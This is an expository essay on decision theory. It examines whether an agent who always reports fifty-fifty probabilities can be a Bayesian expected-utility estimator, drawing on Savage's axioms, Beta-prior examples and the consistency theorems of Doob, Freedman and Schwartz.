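# Can an ignorant agent's probability judgments be the Bayesian estimates of an expected-utility maximiser?

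## Estimating an unknown probability by expected utility

Decision theory studies how people choose, or should choose, when they are unsure of the outcomes. In its standard form, a person assigns probabilities to possible events, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. Someone who estimates the chance of rain this way starts with an opinion and moves towards what a long record of wet and dry days supports.

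Many people do not seem to reason like this. Economists who ask for probabilities in surveys, and psychologists who study how people judge chances, often get the answer "fifty-fifty". *The emergence of "fifty-fifty" probability judgments through Bayesian updating under ambiguity* (Zimper, 2012) considered the extreme case of an ignorant agent, who gives every uncertain event and its complement probability one half and continues to do so whatever data arrive. Zimper argued that such an agent cannot be an expected-utility maximiser who reports Bayesian estimates, because those estimates would approach the true probability. Judging this argument requires knowing what a Bayesian estimate is and in what sense reporting a probability is a choice.

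### The urn

Zimper's example is an urn that holds a large number of balls, each blue, red or green. The agent knows the total but has no information about the proportions. Someone draws a ball, shows its colour, puts it back and draws again, as often as the agent likes. Since every ball goes back, the draws are independent and the chance of blue is the same each time. This true probability of blue, written θ, is the share of blue balls in the urn. The agent thinks it impossible that θ is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and because there are so many balls, we can let θ take any value in between.

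The agent does not know what the urn contains, and even an agent who did would not know which ball comes out next. The terms for handling both uncertainties at once come from Savage (1972), *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". For the urn, a state is a pair (θ, i), where θ is the share of blue balls and i is an endless list of results, blue or not blue, one for each draw. An event is a set of states, such as "the first three draws are blue" or "more than 60 percent of the balls are blue". A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state.

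Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is an act whose consequence is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first is a different act, which leaves a saucer to wash in either state.

Treating θ as unknown raises an old worry. For Savage a probability is a person's own degree of conviction, so a coin has no hidden probability for its owner to be uncertain about. The worry does not apply to the urn, where θ is one count of balls divided by another. For coins, Savage relied on a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a person regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant, so that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally probable. Then that person's probabilities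 are exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and holds a probability distribution over its value. Referring to an unknown θ is then a short way of expressing the judgment that the order is irrelevant.

### From preferences to probabilities

Savage inferred an agent's probabilities from its choices, not from introspection or from asking the agent. If an agent can stake a prize on the next draw being blue or red, and definitely prefers to stake it on blue, then the agent treats blue as more probable.

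Savage proposed seven axioms on preferences among acts that turn this idea into numbers. The first is that the agent can rank any two acts, and that an agent who ranks one act at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, ranks the first at least as high as the third. The second, the sure-thing principle, is that preference between two acts does not depend on outcomes they share. If the agent would rather win the prize on blue than on red, then adding the same prize for green to both bets must not reverse the preference, although people in experiments often do reverse it. The third is that the ranking of consequences is the same whichever event occurs. The fourth is that the size of the prize does not affect which event the agent would bet on. The fifth is that the agent prefers some consequence to another. The sixth is that a strict preference remains when either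 act is changed on a sufficiently improbable event. This requires a very finely divisible set of states, which the endless list of draws helps to supply. The seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences, such as reports about θ.

Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, state the resulting theorem compactly. Preferences satisfy the seven axioms if and only if there are a probability measure μ on the states and a bounded utility function u on the consequences such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

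E[u(f)] > E[u(g)],

where E is the expectation under μ. The measure is unique, and so is the utility function once one has fixed its zero and its unit. The measure is also additive: the probability that one or other of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Strictly, Savage obtained additivity only for finitely many events at a time. Most of modern probability theory needs it for infinite sequences of events, and Pawitan and Lee point to a further continuity condition, due to Villegas, that closes the gap.

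The theorem is about how an agent's preferences can be represented. An agent who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, but need not calculate anything or be aware of having a μ or a u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the derived functions need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might fit the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better. So asking whether an ignorant agent could be an expected-utility maximiser means asking whether some additive μ and some u would make the agent's reports the best available acts, however the agent actually arrives at them.

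The axioms hardly restrict μ. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, compare them to a moral rule of equal treatment, which permits treating everyone equally badly. A person can satisfy all of the axioms and still be certain that smoking is harmless.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In the urn, μ covers θ and the draws together. Zimper (2011), in *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?*, treats this joint measure as the foundation of the standard account of learning, since it connects what the agent sees with what the agent wants to know. It has two ingredients. The prior is the agent's distribution over values of θ before any draw. The likelihood is the probability of the observed draws for a given value of θ. With independent draws, a particular sequence of n results that contains k blues has likelihood

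θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k).

Only the two counts matter, not the order of the colours. If 7 of 10 draws are blue, the sequence is about 2.3 times as probable with a blue share of 0.7 as with a share of 0.5, and about 340 times as probable as with a share of 0.2.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each value of θ and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the agent's distribution over θ given the data. Savage's axioms justify this rule for an agent who satisfies them. Once the agent knows the draws, it can compare acts only by what they yield in the states that remain possible, and the sure-thing principle ensures that the comparison does not depend on what the acts would have yielded in the other states. Savage showed that the probabilities underlying these conditional preferences are the ordinary conditional probabilities, μ(B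 and I)/μ(I) for an event B and information I.

### The report as an act

The agent must announce a number x as the probability of blue. Zimper treats the announcement as an act in Savage's sense. In the state (θ, i), the consequence of reporting x is the distance |x − θ| between the report and the true blue share. A report of 0.5 has the consequence 0.1 in every state where the blue share is 0.6, and 0.4 in every state where it is 0.9. The agent prefers small distances to large ones, and its probability judgment is the x whose act it ranks highest.

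The construction is easy to take literally for the urn, since someone could open it, count the balls and fine the agent according to the error. It is harder to take literally for a survey question about living to seventy-five, because nobody will ever observe θ or fine the respondent. Treating the respondent's answer as an optimal act is then a modelling assumption.

To get a definite number out of the model one must say how much worse a large error is than a small one. The usual choice is squared loss, where the utility of a report is −(x − θ)². Errors here never exceed 1, so this utility lies between −1 and 0 and satisfies Savage's requirement that utility be bounded. Write m for the posterior mean of θ, that is, E[θ] under the posterior. The expected loss of reporting x is

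E[(x − θ)²] = x² − 2xm + E[θ²] = (x − m)² + (E[θ²] − m²).

The first bracket is zero when x = m and positive otherwise. The second is the posterior variance of θ, which the agent's report cannot affect. The best report is therefore the posterior mean m, which is the Bayesian estimate.

The same number, m, is also the agent's probability that the next ball is blue, because that probability is the average chance of blue over the possible values of θ, weighted by the posterior. By the same reasoning, the best report for "not blue" is 1 − m, so the two reports add up to one. Under squared loss, then, the agent reports what we would naturally call its probability for the event. Under other losses, the best report can differ from that probability. With absolute error, for example, the best report is the posterior median.

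Squared loss is partly a convenience, but Savage gave a better reason for it. The loss from an estimate is never negative, and it is zero when the estimate is exactly right. If the loss also varies smoothly near the truth, its slope there must be zero, so for small errors the loss is approximately a constant times the squared error. Savage's example is a person who orders shelving for an unknown quantity of books. A crude analysis puts a sharp corner in the loss at exactly the right length, but the corner disappears once we allow that some books are more worth shelving than others. The approximation holds only near the truth, so it suits an agent with an estimate based on a thousand draws better than an agent with one based on ten.

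### Counting blue balls

The calculation is simplest when the prior belongs to the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution, with a and b positive, has a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b). This has the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two just adds the exponents. After k blues in n draws the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the estimate is

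m = (a + k)/(a + b + n).

One can rewrite this as

m = [(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × a/(a + b) + [n/(a + b + n)] × k/n,

a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency of blue. The sum a + b works like a number of imaginary draws that the agent has already seen. It stays fixed while n grows, so the weight shifts steadily from the prior to the data.

Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of θ is equally likely. Its mean is one half, so before the first draw this agent gives the same answer as an ignorant agent. With 7 blues in 10 draws, the estimate is 8/12, or 0.667, because the observed frequency of 0.7 has five sixths of the weight and the prior mean has the rest. With 600 blues in 1,000 draws, the prior mean has only about 0.2 percent of the weight, and the estimate is 601/1,002, or 0.600 to three places.

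The initial estimate of one half is somewhat suspect. An urn with three colours gives no reason to single out blue, and an agent who spread probability evenly over all possible mixtures of the three would begin with a mean of one third for each. This agent's prior for blue is Beta(1, 2), and the same data lead to estimates of 0.615 after ten draws and 0.599 after a thousand. The difference from the uniform prior's estimates is visible after ten draws but almost gone after a thousand. Gilboa and colleagues make the general point about one half with a question in made-up words, whether all "cydophines" are "abordites". Either class might contain the other, or the two might be disjoint or merely overlap. These four cases have an equal claim to be treated alike, so one half no longer looks like the neutral answer.

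By the formula for expected loss, an agent with the uniform prior who reported one half whatever the evidence would have an expected loss (m − 1/2)² above the minimum.

| Data | Best report | Expected loss of best report | Expected loss of reporting one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 0.500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 7 blue in 10 | 0.667 | 0.0171 | 0.0449 |
| 600 blue in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |

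Before any draws, one half is this agent's best report. After ten draws, the loss from reporting one half is more than two and a half times the loss from the best report, and after a thousand it is more than forty times. If blue kept turning up in 60 percent of the draws, the loss from the best report would approach zero, while the loss from one half would approach 0.01, the square of its distance from 0.6.

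## The argument that an ignorant agent cannot be such an estimator

With a Beta prior, an agent's estimate approaches the true share of blue balls whatever opinion the agent started with. Zimper, whose paper appeared in the journal *Fuzzy Sets and Systems* in 2013, builds the case against the ignorant agent on this fact. The introduction goes through the Beta example and then appeals to a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949, which extends the result to expected-utility maximisers "under fairly general conditions". Zimper concludes that an ignorant agent's judgments "cannot be modeled as the Bayesian estimates of an EU decision maker", where EU stands for expected utility. In steps, the argument is:

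1. The announced probability judgments of an expected-utility maximiser are Bayesian estimates.
2. As the sample grows, Bayesian estimates of an event's chance converge to its true probability θ.
3. The judgments of an ignorant agent stay at one half, whatever θ is.
4. Therefore the judgments of an ignorant agent are not the Bayesian estimates of an expected-utility maximiser.

Nearly all of the argument's substance is in premise 2. Premise 1 follows from treating the report as an act whose consequence is its distance from θ, and premise 3 follows from the definition of ignorance.

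The condition "whatever θ is" is needed because the reports of an agent who always says one half converge to the truth by accident if blue balls make up exactly half of the urn. In Zimper's urn this can happen for at most one colour. The agent is sure that every colour is present, so if blue fills half of the urn, red and green must each fill less than half.

The three colours also allow a shorter argument that needs no data. Suppose a single additive measure μ covers the whole composition of the urn, and the agent reports one half for blue, for red and for green. Under squared loss the best reports are the three means, which add up to 1, but the agent's reports add up to 1.5. The agent's three reports also cannot all be optimal under any other loss function that grows more than proportionally with the error. At most one colour can fill more than half the urn, and each of the other two then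 falls short of one half by more than that colour exceeds it. Lowering at least one of the three reports therefore reduces its expected loss.

This shortcut does not work in Zimper's model, which has a separate state space for each pair of an event and its complement, and so does not connect the agent's beliefs about blue with its beliefs about red. The agent's reports of one half for blue and one half for not blue add up to 1, as they should. The argument that the ignorant agent cannot be a Bayesian estimator must therefore rest on how the agent responds to data.

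### Two definitions of ignorance

Zimper describes the ignorant agent in two ways. At the start of the paper, the agent always reports one half. In the urn example and the main theorem, the agent reports one half from some finite sample size onward. This agent might begin at 0.3 and follow the observed frequency for a while first. An earlier version of the paper, *The emergence of "fifty-fifty" probability judgements in a conditional Savage world* (Zimper, 2012), has a weaker result, in which the reports approach one half but need never equal it.

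The argument as Zimper puts it does not depend on whether the reports are always one half, eventually one half, or one half only in the limit. In all three cases the reports converge to one half, and a sequence has at most one limit, so they cannot converge to 0.6.

The differences do affect how much mathematics the argument needs. Take an expected-utility agent who believes that the draws are independent and who reports under squared loss. Let m be its current estimate and v the variance of its current belief about θ. After one more blue ball the estimate is

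E[θ²]/E[θ] = m + v/m,

and after a ball of another colour it is m − v/(1 − m). Every draw moves the estimate unless v is zero. Under the uniform prior v is 1/12, and a single blue ball takes the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. So an agent of this kind who reports exactly one half both before and after a draw must already be certain that θ is one half. The same holds for every utility function that Zimper allows, since a blue ball shifts the agent's belief towards higher values of θ and the best report rises with it. Against exact and persistent reports of one half, then, we need neither an unlimited sample nor a consistency theorem.

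The long run matters when reports are only roughly one half. After 600 blues in 1,000 draws, one more blue ball moves the uniform-prior estimate by about 0.0004, too little to detect in a respondent who rounds to whole percentages. It is easier to detect that the respondent still answers 50% when 60% of the draws have been blue. To show that this answer conflicts with Bayesian estimation, we need to know what value the estimates approach as the draws continue.

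### What the convergence premise assumes

Premise 2 is not true of all Bayesian estimates. Zimper's formal version, Observation 4, requires the prior to have full support on (0, 1). Then, for almost all θ, the expected-utility agent's report almost surely converges to θ. "Almost surely" allows for exceptional sequences that have probability zero, such as an endless run of blue from a mixed urn, and "almost all θ" allows for a set of exceptional values to which the prior gives probability zero.

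*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) states the exact conditions under which Doob's result holds. Premise 2 rests on five assumptions, drawn from these conditions and those in Zimper's model.

1. The prior has full support. The agent rules out no interval of values of θ. If it were sure that blue fills less than half of the urn, no sample could bring its estimate to 0.6.
2. The agent believes that the draws are independent and that each has the same chance θ of blue, and it is right about this. An agent who suspected the person at the urn of choosing which balls to show would use a different likelihood.
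3. The data identify θ. In Miller's formulation, any two different values of θ must give different probabilities to some possible observation. This is true of the urn if the agent sees the colours, since the chance of blue on any draw is θ itself. It would be false if the agent learned only that a ball had come out.
4. The agent chooses its report for accuracy. Zimper assumes that utility falls with distance from θ and is strictly concave, so that large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones. Once the posterior has piled up at θ, any agent who prefers smaller errors will report θ. Strict concavity makes the best report unique before that point. None of this applies to a respondent who mainly wants to finish the questionnaire.
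5. The sample grows without limit. Convergence leaves open what the agent reports after ten draws, or after any other fixed number.

Bayes' rule is missing from the list because it is part of what "Bayesian estimate" means. Savage's axioms imply none of the five.

*Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) says that a major drawback of Doob's theorem is that it does not specify the parameter values at which the posterior is consistent. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also warns that exceptional values of θ with probability zero "under the agent's prior" are less harmless than they may seem, because a badly chosen prior can give probability zero to nearly everything. The problem does not arise for Beta priors, since their estimates converge for every θ between 0 and 1, as Zimper pointed out in 2011.

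The sentence in Zimper's introduction is therefore stronger than Observation 4. If every expected-utility agent who meets these conditions converges, then no agent who meets them is ignorant, but an expected-utility agent who does not meet them might be. Zimper probably omitted the condition for brevity, since the sentence refers the reader to the later section and Zimper states the condition elsewhere. The 2011 paper says that estimates converge when the agent considers the true value possible, and the earlier version of the fifty-fifty paper also assumes full support.

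One could reply that the example implies a prior with full support, because the agent has no information about the proportions, and ruling out an interval of them would mean claiming to have some. This is a fair reason to think that a sensible person facing the urn would have such a prior. But an expected-utility maximiser need not have one, because it can hold firm opinions without evidence.

### Three readings of the conclusion

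Someone who accepts Zimper's conclusion might be accepting any of three claims, which need very different support.

The strongest version of the claim is that no expected-utility maximiser could report the same probabilities as the ignorant agent, whatever its prior, view of the data and utility function. An agent who is certain from the outset that θ is one half is a counterexample when the options are blue and not blue.

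Observation 4 shows that no expected-utility maximiser who satisfies the five assumptions could report this way, though it does not cover the case where θ is one half or the possible exceptional values.

The descriptive claim is that some expected-utility maximisers may stay at one half, but that they do not resemble the people who answer "fifty-fifty" in surveys. Zimper aims to explain those answers, so much of the paper's interest depends on this claim. No theorem can settle it, because it concerns what respondents believe.

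An earlier paper, *A Parsimonious Model of Subjective Life Expectancy* (Ludwig and Zimper, 2007), gives an example of an argument for a descriptive claim. It compares the survival chances people stated in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey, with life-table estimates. At 80, men overestimated their chance of living to 95 by 17.28 percentage points on average, and women by 8.54. If people approach the truth as they gain experience, those 80-year-olds should have overestimated by much more at 50. Yet 50-year-olds underestimated their survival chances, men by 13.70 points and women by 15.07. Ludwig and Zimper conclude that a Bayesian account of the whole pattern would need "highly implausible prior beliefs".

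The comparison is looser than it looks, because the 50-year-olds and the 80-year-olds were different people answering different questions, one about reaching 80 and the other about reaching 95. The same person could be too pessimistic about reaching 80 and too optimistic about reaching 95. But comparing the prior that the Bayesian account requires with what people report is the right way to test a descriptive claim. The corresponding evidence about fifty-fifty answers would have to show that respondents do not hold the kinds of belief that would keep an expected-utility maximiser's estimate at one half.

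### What a failure to converge refutes

Suppose a respondent watches many thousands of draws, about 60 percent of them blue, and still answers "one half". Expected utility and the five assumptions together lead us to expect an answer near 0.6, so at least one of them must be wrong. We can't conclude from the answer alone that expected utility is wrong, because the mistake may be the assumption that the sample is large enough for this agent.

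Economists who test Bayesian updating face the same difficulty. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that people can fail a standard test either because they are not Bayesians or because they are wrong about how their data arise. In Molavi's example, a decision-maker starts with probability 0.5 for one of two states. After receiving a signal, the decision-maker moves to 0.8 with probability one quarter and to certainty with probability three quarters. A belief that can only rise looks irrational, since a Bayesian should not expect to become more confident on average. But suppose the decision-maker had also given probability 0.4375 to a third signal, which would have ruled the state out, and this signal in fact never occurs. Then the average that the decision-maker expected was

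0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5,

and every step obeys Bayes' rule. Molavi proves that, if we do not restrict what people believe about their data, Bayes' rule excludes almost nothing. Its main remaining requirement is that people do not come to believe what they once gave probability zero. An agent who says one half before and after the data meets that requirement trivially.

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that even in the laboratory, any behaviour, including beliefs that barely respond to evidence, is consistent with standard updating if subjects may hold any view of how the experiment works. Generating the information in front of the subjects can restrict those views and so give the theory testable implications. This favours Zimper's urn, where the agent watches the draws and can have as many as it likes. The views of a survey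 respondent who has picked up scattered facts about mortality are much harder to restrict.

If almost any behaviour can count as Bayesian, defending expected utility in this way shows little. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, prove another "anything goes" result, for messages such as "A is at least twice as likely as B", and conclude that theorists must restrict how messages relate to the world. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, ask for a plausible explanation of why the agent misreads the data, and propose distrust. In their model, an agent who hears that a process σ produced a signal updates as if the process were τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where τ is the agent's degree of trust and ρ is an alternative process.

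This account is testable. If a signal becomes rarer by the same factor in every state, a fully trusting Bayesian will draw the same conclusion from it as before, but a distrustful one may not. Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 percent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the process they faced. This is some reason to doubt the second assumption on the list, at least for people who have only been told how their data arise.

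So we need evidence about a specific assumption in the bundle before we can blame it. Zimper keeps the belief in independent draws and the concern for accuracy but gives up additive probabilities, citing the many experiments since Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work in which people violate the sure-thing principle. These experiments are good evidence that many people are not expected-utility maximisers, but weaker evidence that this keeps a particular respondent at one half, since the same person may also distrust the data or give a round number to get through the survey.

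## What the consistency theorems prove

Zimper relies on Joseph Doob's theorem for the claim that Bayesian estimates converge to the truth, and Zimper's formal result holds for "almost all" values of θ. Later theorems prove more than this for trials with two outcomes, such as drawing a ball that is either blue or not, but much less for experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. It matters which theorem the argument against the ignorant agent uses, because Doob's applies to every prior, including one that always keeps the estimate at one half.

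### Doob's theorem

Doob's 1949 theorem concerns an agent who does not know θ and will see an unlimited series of independent draws from the distribution P_θ. As with the urn, the agent's prior Π and the distributions P_θ together determine a joint measure μ over θ and the observations X₁, X₂, ….

In the version that Miller proves in full, the theorem needs two conditions, apart from mild restrictions on the spaces in which observations and parameters lie. The probability P_θ(A) of any event A must be a measurable function of θ, so that one can average it over the prior. The data must also identify θ. Then, for every measurable function g of the parameter with a finite prior expectation,

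E[g(θ) | X₁, …, Xₙ] → g(θ) as n → ∞, with μ-probability one.

For the urn, taking g(θ) = θ shows that the posterior mean converges to the true share of blue balls. A second form of the theorem covers the whole posterior. It states that the posterior is consistent at every θ in some set with prior probability one. This means that if the draws come from P_θ for a fixed θ in that set, then with probability one the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ approaches one. Neither form restricts the prior.

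Doob gave little more than an outline of a proof, but for the urn the argument is short.

The proof starts from the law of large numbers. For any given θ, the observed frequency of blue, k/n, converges to θ with probability one, so an endless sequence of draws determines θ. In the general theorem, we recover P_θ from the frequencies of many different events and then θ from P_θ, which requires identification. Most of Miller's proof shows that the rule leading from data to parameter is measurable. This is easy for the urn, since the rule is a limit of averages.

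Before each draw, the agent's expectation of its next estimate equals its current estimate, so the sequence of estimates is a martingale. An agent with the uniform prior, for example, thinks its first estimate of 1/2 equally likely to move to 2/3 or to 1/3. Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, they approach a limit with μ-probability one, by the martingale convergence theorem. Roughly, this is because the estimate can move only a limited amount in total. The expected squared changes over all future draws add up to the prior variance of θ, which is 1/12 for the uniform prior, and the first draw alone accounts for a third of that. The limit is the expectation of θ given the entire list of draws, which is θ itself because the entire list reveals θ.

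So far, the conclusion is about θ and the draws together. To turn it into a conclusion about fixed values of θ, we can write the joint probability of convergence as an average over the prior:

1 = ∫ P_θ(the estimates converge to θ) dΠ(θ).

The probabilities inside the integral are at most one, so their average can be one only if they all equal one, except perhaps on a set of θ values to which Π gives probability zero. This is why the result holds for "almost every θ". The same reasoning, applied to the probability of each interval with rational endpoints, gives the result for the whole posterior. There are only countably many such intervals, so their exceptional sets together still have probability zero.

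### Whose "almost every"?

The size of the exceptional set can vary with the agent's beliefs. An agent who is certain that θ is one half satisfies every condition of the theorem. Its estimate stays at one half, which the agent believes equals θ from the start. Every other value of θ can belong to the exceptional set, because the agent gives those values a total probability of zero. The theorem holds trivially for this agent, but an observer who knows that the urn is 60 percent blue can't use it to predict what the agent will report.

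Barron and colleagues raised this objection in 1999. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the theorem useful. If the prior has a density that is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has length zero. Miller grants that we still cannot say whether convergence holds at any particular value.

An agent who regards the draws from the urn as independent, with a fixed chance θ of blue, expects to estimate θ accurately after many draws, whatever its prior over θ. Under that prior, the observed frequency of blue after n draws has an expected squared error of E[θ(1 − θ)]/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, so it does at least as well. The agent therefore expects its estimate after 1,000 draws to have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.016. This holds for an agent with a uniform prior and also for one who is certain that θ is one half, who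 expects no error at all. If the urn is in fact 60 percent blue, the second agent's estimate will be off by 0.1 however many balls it sees.

### The urn: every value in the support

Beta priors do better than Doob's theorem guarantees. Subtracting the observed frequency from the estimate m = (a + k)/(a + b + n) gives

m − k/n = [(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × [a/(a + b) − k/n].

The second bracket always lies between −1 and 1, so the estimate is never further from the frequency than (a + b)/(a + b + n). For the uniform prior this is 2/(n + 2), or about 0.002 after 1,000 draws. The bound holds for every sequence of colours, and the posterior variance, m(1 − m)/(a + b + n + 1), also shrinks to zero on every sequence. The posterior therefore concentrates at θ whenever the frequency converges to θ. By the law of large numbers, this happens with probability one for each θ between 0 and 1. Doob's theorem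 alone would not rule out a failure at exactly 0.6 under the uniform prior, since a single value has prior probability zero.

The prior need not belong to the Beta family. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, proved that if each observation has finitely many possible values, the posterior is consistent at exactly the parameter values in the prior's support. The agent drawing from the urn therefore learns θ if and only if its prior gives positive probability to every interval around θ. The value θ itself may have probability zero.

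One can see why from the likelihood. Write f for the observed frequency k/n and let

K(f, θ) = f log(f/θ) + (1 − f) log[(1 − f)/(1 − θ)].

This quantity is zero when θ = f and grows as θ moves away from f in either direction. The likelihood at θ is its maximum multiplied by exp(−nK(f, θ)), so the likelihood of values that fit the data worse shrinks exponentially with n, relative to the maximum. With f = 0.6, K is 0.0201 at θ = 0.5. After 1,000 draws, the data are about 560 million times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.5.

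Now suppose that the true value is θ₀ and take any interval I around it. Because K is continuous, there is a smaller interval N around θ₀ and a positive number δ such that, once f is close enough to θ₀, K is smaller everywhere in N than anywhere outside I, by at least δ. The posterior odds of "outside I" against "in N" are then at most

exp(−nδ)/Π(N).

This goes to zero whenever Π(N) is positive, however small. Suppose an agent gives the interval from 0.59 to 0.61 a probability of one in a million and puts the rest on values of one half or less. After 600 blues in 1,000 draws, it favours the interval by at least 450 to 1. But if Π(N) is zero for some interval around θ₀, no data can raise it, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

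The bound needs no exception for particular sequences, because once the frequency is near θ₀, the rest follows by arithmetic. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives sharp bounds of this kind for a die with any finite number of sides. They apply to every sequence of throws and to all agents whose priors put enough weight on every reasonable part of the parameter space.

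Freedman's theorem lets us strengthen Zimper's Observation 4 by dropping the qualification "almost all". If the prior has full support, the expected-utility agent's report converges to θ for every θ between 0 and 1. Such an agent's reports therefore approach one half only when θ is one half.

### Experiments with infinitely many outcomes

In the same paper, Freedman showed that full support is no longer enough when an observation can take infinitely many values. Suppose each draw produces a whole number with no upper limit, so that the unknown parameter is an infinite list of probabilities, one for each number. For any true list that gives positive probability to infinitely many numbers, and any false list, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true list. Yet on almost every sequence of draws, the posterior converges to certainty in the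 false list.

The agent has seen only finitely many of the numbers at any time, yet it must have beliefs about all of them. A prior with strong assumptions about the unseen numbers can pair the right hypothesis about the common numbers with a badly wrong one about the rare ones. Rare numbers keep turning up, and each one is evidence against the hypotheses closest to the truth.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, acknowledge that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a peculiar prior, but give two reasons to take the problem seriously. One is a theorem that Freedman published in 1965. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that the set misses entirely, and meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. In the problem with infinitely many outcomes, the pairs of true distribution and prior for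 which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set, so inconsistency is typical in this topological sense.

However, a meagre set can still be probable. Belot (2013) points out in *Bayesian Orgulity* that the interval from 0 to 1 has meagre subsets of length one, the same length as the whole interval. Some priors are also consistent at every list of probabilities. One way to build such a prior is to break a random fraction off a stick of length one to get the probability of the first number, then a random fraction of what remains to get the probability of the second, and so on. The resulting prior is consistent at every list if the fractions are independent, can fall in any interval between 0 and 1, and have expectations that add up to infinity.

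The other reason is an example that uses the kind of prior practising statisticians had proposed. An agent repeatedly measures an unknown quantity θ with independent errors, and knows only that the error distribution is symmetric around zero. Diaconis and Freedman gave θ a normal prior. For the error distribution they used a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over unknown distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. For some smooth, symmetric error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never settles. When the true θ is 0, the estimate from a large sample is near some fixed number γ about half the time and near −γ the other half, while the ordinary average of the measurements converges to 0. θ is a single number, like the share of blue balls, but the estimate fails because the agent must also learn an entire error distribution.

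### Schwartz's condition and identification

Two years after Freedman's first paper, Schwartz's *On Bayes Procedures* (1965) gave conditions that rule out such failures. The conditions use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis from the truth, which is the average amount by which one observation lowers the logarithm of the ratio of the hypothesis's likelihood to the truth's. For a two-outcome trial, this is K(θ₀, θ) from the previous argument.

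Schwartz requires the prior to give positive probability, for every δ > 0, to the set of hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is less than δ. The theorem also requires statistical tests that separate the truth from everything outside a given neighbourhood of it, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the neighbourhood converges to one. As with the urn, the likelihood of distant hypotheses falls exponentially relative to the truth's, and the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses whose likelihood falls more slowly.

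With infinitely many outcomes, this condition is stronger than requiring the truth to lie in the support. A hypothesis can give the first million numbers almost exactly their true probabilities but give later numbers far too little. Such a hypothesis is close to the truth in the ordinary sense, but its divergence from the truth may be enormous or even infinite.

One of Schwartz's examples shows that this can happen with a single unknown number. The observations lie between 0 and 1, and the parameter θ lies between 0 and 1/2. The true value is θ = 0, under which all observations are equally likely. If θ is slightly above 0, observations smaller than θ are almost impossible. Such small observations do occasionally occur when θ = 0, and each one is very strong evidence against the values of θ just above it. Only values of θ extremely close to 0 avoid this, because no observation so far has been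 smaller than they are. A uniform prior gives these values enough weight for the posterior to converge to the truth. A prior whose density falls very steeply towards 0 gives them too little, so the posterior does not converge to the truth even though 0 is in the prior's support.

The uniform prior in this example violates Schwartz's condition, since all values of θ close to 0 have a very large divergence from the truth. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn 2017) gives another example, a distribution of known width and unknown location. Any shift in location makes the divergence infinite, yet the posterior is still consistent. Kleijn concludes that Freedman's 1965 theorem shows only that a condition was missing. Doob's theorem may be enough for a Bayesian, but someone who asks whether the method works at a given true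 value needs a further restriction on the prior.

More recent work focuses on identification. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* considers models with finitely many parameters and a prior that satisfies Schwartz's condition. The posterior must then approach the true distribution of the data, so it can miss the true parameter only if parameter values far from the true one produce distributions arbitrarily close to the true distribution. The paper's condition, "sequential identifiability", rules this out, and so is stronger than ordinary identification, which rules out only exact matches. For models with continuous data, the condition can fail only if the model contains probability densities that oscillate faster and faster around the true density. The paper describes such failures as "essentially self-inflicted", because the modeller would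 have to know the true density to build in those oscillations.

A two-outcome trial avoids all these problems. Each draw is blue or not, so there are no unseen outcomes about which the prior could be biased. A small change in θ changes the probability of either outcome only slightly, so values of θ close enough to the true one have as small a divergence from it as one likes, and full support implies Schwartz's condition. Sequential identifiability also holds, because θ is the chance of blue, so only a value of θ close to 0.6 can give a distribution close to that of a 60 percent urn.

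It is less clear that someone estimating their chance of living to seventy-five is in the same position. If that person thinks the chance depends on many unknown quantities, they have more than one θ to estimate. Diaconis and Freedman warn that in high-dimensional problems arbitrary details of the prior can outweigh the data, however much data there is.

### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

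Belot instead uses these theorems to charge that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance, which he calls "orgulity", an old word for pride.

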